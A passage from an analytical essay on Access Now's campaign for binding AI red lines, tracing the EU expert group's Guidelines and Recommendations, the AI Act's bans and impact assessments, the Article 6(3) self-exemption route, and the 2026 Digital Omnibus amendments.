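Daniel Leufer told EUobserver in 2022 that Access Now had pushed for red lines. This is credible, because the organisation had called for them in print before the December draft and again when the Guidelines were published. But Leufer was speaking three years later, and Hidvégi had held the seat. The available documents do not show whether she joined the Red Lines subgroup, which uses she wanted the group to rule out, or what she did when industry members threatened to leave. Metzinger and Pachl do not mention her in their accounts.

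The members signed the document only as a whole, so her signature does not show that she agreed to dropping the red lines. Nor does it make Access Now a party to ethics washing, if that term implies intent, because the organisation asked for binding rules on the day the Guidelines came out.

The signature may still have helped make the Guidelines look better than Access Now thought they were. Support from a digital rights organisation gives such a text more credibility than support from another software company, and Smuha could later cite the absence of dissent in its defence. If Hidvégi had abstained and attached her reasons, readers could have learned from the Guidelines themselves that a member wanted red lines, instead of having to learn it from blog posts and newspaper interviews.

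She also had a reason to sign. The group had not yet written the Recommendations, which would advise the Commission on legislation, and refusing to join the consensus might have made it harder for her to win support for binding rules in them.

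## What binding rules did Access Now demand, and what became law?

The expert group returned to the red lines in its Recommendations of June 2019. This time it asked lawmakers to ban the mass scoring of individuals, according to ALLAI's summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. ALLAI's founders had contributed to the Recommendations. The group also recommended "mandatory self-identification", which JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) describes as requiring whoever deploys an AI system to disclose that it is not human. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reports that the members also spoke out against mass surveillance and lethal weapons.

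All four subjects from Metzinger and Bergmann's list therefore returned in some form, though the group did not ask for a ban on all of them. Its warning about surveillance was rather soft. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group as writing that a pervasive system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", which leaves governments plenty of room for less extreme surveillance. The members probably agreed more easily this time because they were advising lawmakers, whereas a red line in the Guidelines would have been a direct instruction to companies to stop doing something.

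In *European Union*, its statement on the report, Access Now applauded the calls to ban mass scoring, strengthen limits on biometrics and set specific criteria for red lines. But it thought the group's overriding aim was to get companies and public bodies to use as much AI as possible, as soon as possible. Hidvégi, a member of the group that wrote the report, said Europe needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms", not more uptake in every sector.

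For example, a public office that considers an AI system and decides to hire two more clerks instead may have made the right choice for the people it serves, but it has failed if the goal is uptake. In the group's defence, it was bound to show some enthusiasm for AI in a report on investment. The group also advised the Commission to make rules stricter as the risk from a system grows, an approach that Access Now opposed for the next few years.

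### The demands of 2020 and 2021

In February 2020, the European Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law. It proposed to regulate mainly "high-risk" systems. A system would generally count as high-risk only if both the sector (health care, for example) and the intended use carried significant risks, although some uses, such as hiring, could count in any sector.

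In its *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (May 2020), which is marked as a draft, Access Now asked the EU to ban uses of AI where no safeguard or remedy could fix the problem. It wanted all other uses, in every sector, to undergo a human rights impact assessment, which would check whether and how a system would affect people's rights. Whoever wanted to develop or deploy the system would bear the burden of proof. The assessment would be public, and people affected by the system could contest a finding that it was low-risk.

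Access Now was firmest about biometric mass surveillance, such as cameras that identify everyone who crosses a square. It wanted a permanent end to the practice, however accurate or cheap the technology became, whether the police, schools, local councils or companies were using it. It would have allowed targeted identity checks to continue under clear laws.

In its submission, Access Now also wanted the EU to stop funding software that claims to read emotions from faces. The EU had spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to detect whether travellers were lying by asking them 13 questions in front of a webcam. Access Now called the method scientifically questionable.

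Access Now preferred national centres of expertise to a new AI regulator. The centres would help existing regulators but have no regulatory powers themselves. This is a weak point in its scheme, because the existing regulators would have had to police an assessment for every AI system in Europe, and by Access Now's own account they were already short of money and staff.

Access Now joined 61 other organisations in January 2021 in an open letter to the Commission, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021). They singled out five areas, but did not ask for the same thing in each:

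- an explicit ban on biometric mass surveillance
- a ban on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them
- a ban or moratorium on AI in border control, until independent assessments found that it complied with human rights law
- legal restrictions on AI that unduly limits access to welfare and other social rights
- legal limits on software that assesses the risk posed by defendants

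The five did not include autonomous weapons or long-term risks, which had taken up much of the expert group's time. The signatories were concerned with systems that authorities were already using on migrants, claimants and suspects.

### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, between the submission and the letter. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology companies had founded the nonprofit in 2016. Access Now had joined about a year before resigning, while Hidvégi sat in the expert group. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help establish good practice.

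Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it was leaving the Partnership on AI because civil society's role was shrinking and it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that members disagreed so widely that the resulting publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted impact assessments and bans. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour.

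Access Now could have made most of these complaints about the expert group too, but it stayed there. It did not explain in the letter why it treated the two bodies differently, but they differed in at least two ways. The expert group advised an institution that can propose laws, while the Partnership could only try to persuade its members. The expert group also had a fixed term, which had ended by October 2020, so Access Now no longer had to decide whether to remain.

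### Rights or risks?

Two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé (2021) set out the argument behind Access Now's demands in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. They argued that a company can sensibly weigh its own operational risks, but the Commission's plan would have companies weigh those risks against other people's rights, and a company that wants to sell a product has an interest in concluding that the danger is small.

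Access Now's model for binding rules was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. For instance, it gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, whether or not the processing is risky. But some of its provisions depend on risk, and Access Now thought these were weak. A company decides whether its own processing is risky enough to need an impact assessment, so it can avoid the assessment by deciding that it isn't.

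They also argued that systems that seem harmless can do damage. Software that guesses people's gender from their faces, for example, is widespread and usually considered trivial, but it systematically misclassifies transgender people. They thought some uses, such as remote biometric identification, were incompatible with human rights, and that calling them "high-risk" wrongly suggested that safeguards could make them acceptable.

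The article overstates its case when it calls rights "non-negotiable", since Access Now's own 2020 submission had relied on the proportionality test, which involves weighing rights against other interests. The article's argument about who does the weighing is stronger.

### One program under two schemes

The invented welfare office buys another program, which reads scanned benefit applications and sorts them into complete and incomplete, and clerks deal with the complete ones first. The firm that makes the program trained it on typed forms, so it often marks handwritten forms as incomplete. People who write by hand, many of them old or disabled, wait two months longer for their money. The firm hasn't noticed and considers the program low-risk.

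The AI Act lists software that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits as a high-risk use. But Access Now, in *A call to EU legislators* (2026), explained how a provider can get out of the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), it can decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk. One permitted ground is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, and sorting paperwork sounds like one. The firm would document its reasoning, make an entry in a public EU database and sell the program. The office would not have to carry out an impact assessment. A regulator could demand the firm's reasoning and overrule it, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem. (The ranking software from the earlier example could not escape in this way, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.)

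Under Access Now's scheme, the firm or the office would have to show that the program did not violate anyone's rights before using it, whatever the firm thought of the risk. They might still miss the problem with handwriting, but they would have to ask who could lose out, and a disability organisation could read the answer and challenge it.

The same office would also have to assess its spam filter. The main argument for a risk-based law is that regulators and companies have limited time and should spend it where the harm could be greatest. Palumbo (2025) notes in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* that people value the approach because its duties are scalable and proportionate. A small company with a harmless product doesn't need a lawyer before it can start. Some critics of the Commission's plan wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now replied that the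 point of identifying risks was to protect rights, not to limit the number of regulated systems.

Access Now accepted a limited role for risk. Once a system had been assessed, the result could determine how many safeguards it needed, so the spam filter would presumably get through quickly. The two sides were therefore closer than the slogan "rights, not risks" suggests. In the example, letting the seller do the grading causes more of the trouble than grading systems by risk. A risk-based law with independent graders might catch the fault, while a rights-based law might miss it if the firm assessed itself. Access Now seems to have seen this, since in 2021 it asked for independent experts and regulators to assess systems before use and regularly afterwards.

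Scholars have also questioned how far apart the two approaches are. Vargas and De Gregorio find that EU risk regulation increasingly relies on fundamental rights and democracy, and less on scientific evidence. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, doubt that rights drive EU rules on AI at all, and warn against taking the rules' rights language at face value. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, looks for ways to make the AI Act more risk-based, for example through guidelines and technical standards. Leufer and Hidvégi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, still argue that the move away from the GDPR's approach undermines the Act's protection of human rights, and that other countries may copy this move.

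### What the AI Act forbids

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with a risk-based structure and a short list of bans. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the list covered subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, some kinds of social scoring, and some live biometric identification by police.

Access Now and more than 110 other organisations asked for changes that November. Hidvégi said the priority was "not to have an EU law on AI" but to have one that protected people's rights effectively. The organisations wanted to delete the broad exceptions to the ban on biometric identification and to add bans on emotion recognition and some biometric categorisation, according to the text Amnesty International (2021) published. CADE's *Civil society groups urge EU to prioritise fundamental rights in AI regulation* adds that they wanted to require organisations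 using high-risk systems to carry out human rights impact assessments.

They got part of this in the final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which bans more practices than the proposal did. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the added practices, including predicting that an individual will commit a crime, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build databases, and some emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The table compares the law in December 2026 with the four subjects on the 2018 list.

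| Candidate in 2018 | Rule in the AI Act | Main exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Banned for public and private bodies if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Other scoring is legal; credit scoring counts as high-risk |
| Biometric identification | Police may not identify people live in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes; no ban on identifying people later from recordings |
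| Covert AI | No ban, but chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes need a label | No notice needed where it is obvious; exceptions for some law enforcement |
| Autonomous weapons | None | The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

The rules on covert AI are the newest. They started to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules come close to what the group wanted in the December draft, although they impose a duty to disclose rather than a red line.

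On biometrics, the law falls well short of what Access Now wanted. The police may still use live facial recognition in the listed cases, and searching a crowd for one suspect means scanning everyone's face. The ban also doesn't apply to shops or other private users, who are instead subject to the high-risk rules and data protection law. The ban on predicting crime doesn't cover software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries, although the 2021 letter objected to such software too.

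### The seven requirements and impact assessments

Recital 27 of the Act, part of the introductory text that explains the Act's aims, names the Guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding ethical principles. It encourages developers to apply them where possible and suggests them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

Several requirements also have binding counterparts elsewhere in the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards for human oversight, accuracy, robustness, data quality and transparency. The Act imposes no comparable general duty on societal and environmental well-being, which is left largely to the voluntary codes.

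Lawmakers also made impact assessments compulsory, but only for some users of high-risk systems. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. All of them must report the result to a regulator.

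Access Now had asked for an assessment of every system, which would have included the biased program that marks down an applicant's CV. Under the law, hiring software is high-risk, so its maker has duties, but an ordinary private employer doesn't have to carry out an Article 27 assessment of it. The welfare office would have to assess its ranking software, which it could have left unassessed under the Guidelines.

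### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had started to apply, the Commission proposed to postpone them. The delay would affect, for example, software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The proposal became the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that has been in force since 27 July 2026.

The duties for most such uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that national authorities were not ready. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped negotiate it, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the regulation gave companies legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

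The explanation about standards is reasonable but incomplete. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, and without them it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate" accuracy means. But industry also plays a large part in writing them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. That is a larger share than business had in the expert group, and the standards have legal effects that the Guidelines never had.

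Access Now opposed the Omnibus from the start of 2026. The Commission had wanted to delete the duty to register systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). In its February letter, which dozens of organisations and several academics signed, Access Now argued that regulators would then not know how many companies had exempted themselves. It said nobody would notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another only six. The Commission estimated that the deletion would save each company €100, or about two and a half hours of work.

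Lawmakers kept the duty to register systems and wrote in the final text that registration "remains crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, which is close to the letter's argument. But they shortened the required entry. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of Access Now and eight other organisations, points out that providers no longer have to publish why they exempted a system or in which countries they sell it. The disability organisation in the example could find out that the sorting program exists, but not why its maker thought it harmless.

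EDRi also warned that the delay gives makers a reason to rush systems to market. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 may escape the high-risk duties unless its maker changes it substantially. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The organisations welcomed the survival of the impact assessments, but they worried about a provision that an office can now refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap. The office might treat that as sufficient, although a benefits system can harm people through its design as well as its use of their data.

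The Omnibus also added the first new bans since the Act's adoption. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

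Although Access Now had campaigned for bans for eight years, in EDRi's paper it and its partners criticised this ban on intimate images. They called the harms real and severe, but objected that lawmakers had rushed the ban through a law meant to simplify technical rules, when the Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibitions. They also feared that vague wording would lead companies to block lawful sexual content and health information, and said the text focused on whether a person is identifiable when the real issue is consent.

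The complaint about consent is hard to reconcile with the final wording, which applies the ban only where explicit consent is lacking. Lawmakers also exempted medical uses and did not hold providers liable for every misuse if they had adequate safeguards. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because lawmakers could weaken a ban with the same haste. EDRi's paper also names harms that lawmakers did not address while they were adding bans. European companies may still build systems that are illegal in the EU and sell them abroad, and border guards may still use emotion recognition, the technology whose scientific basis Access Now had attacked in May 2020.
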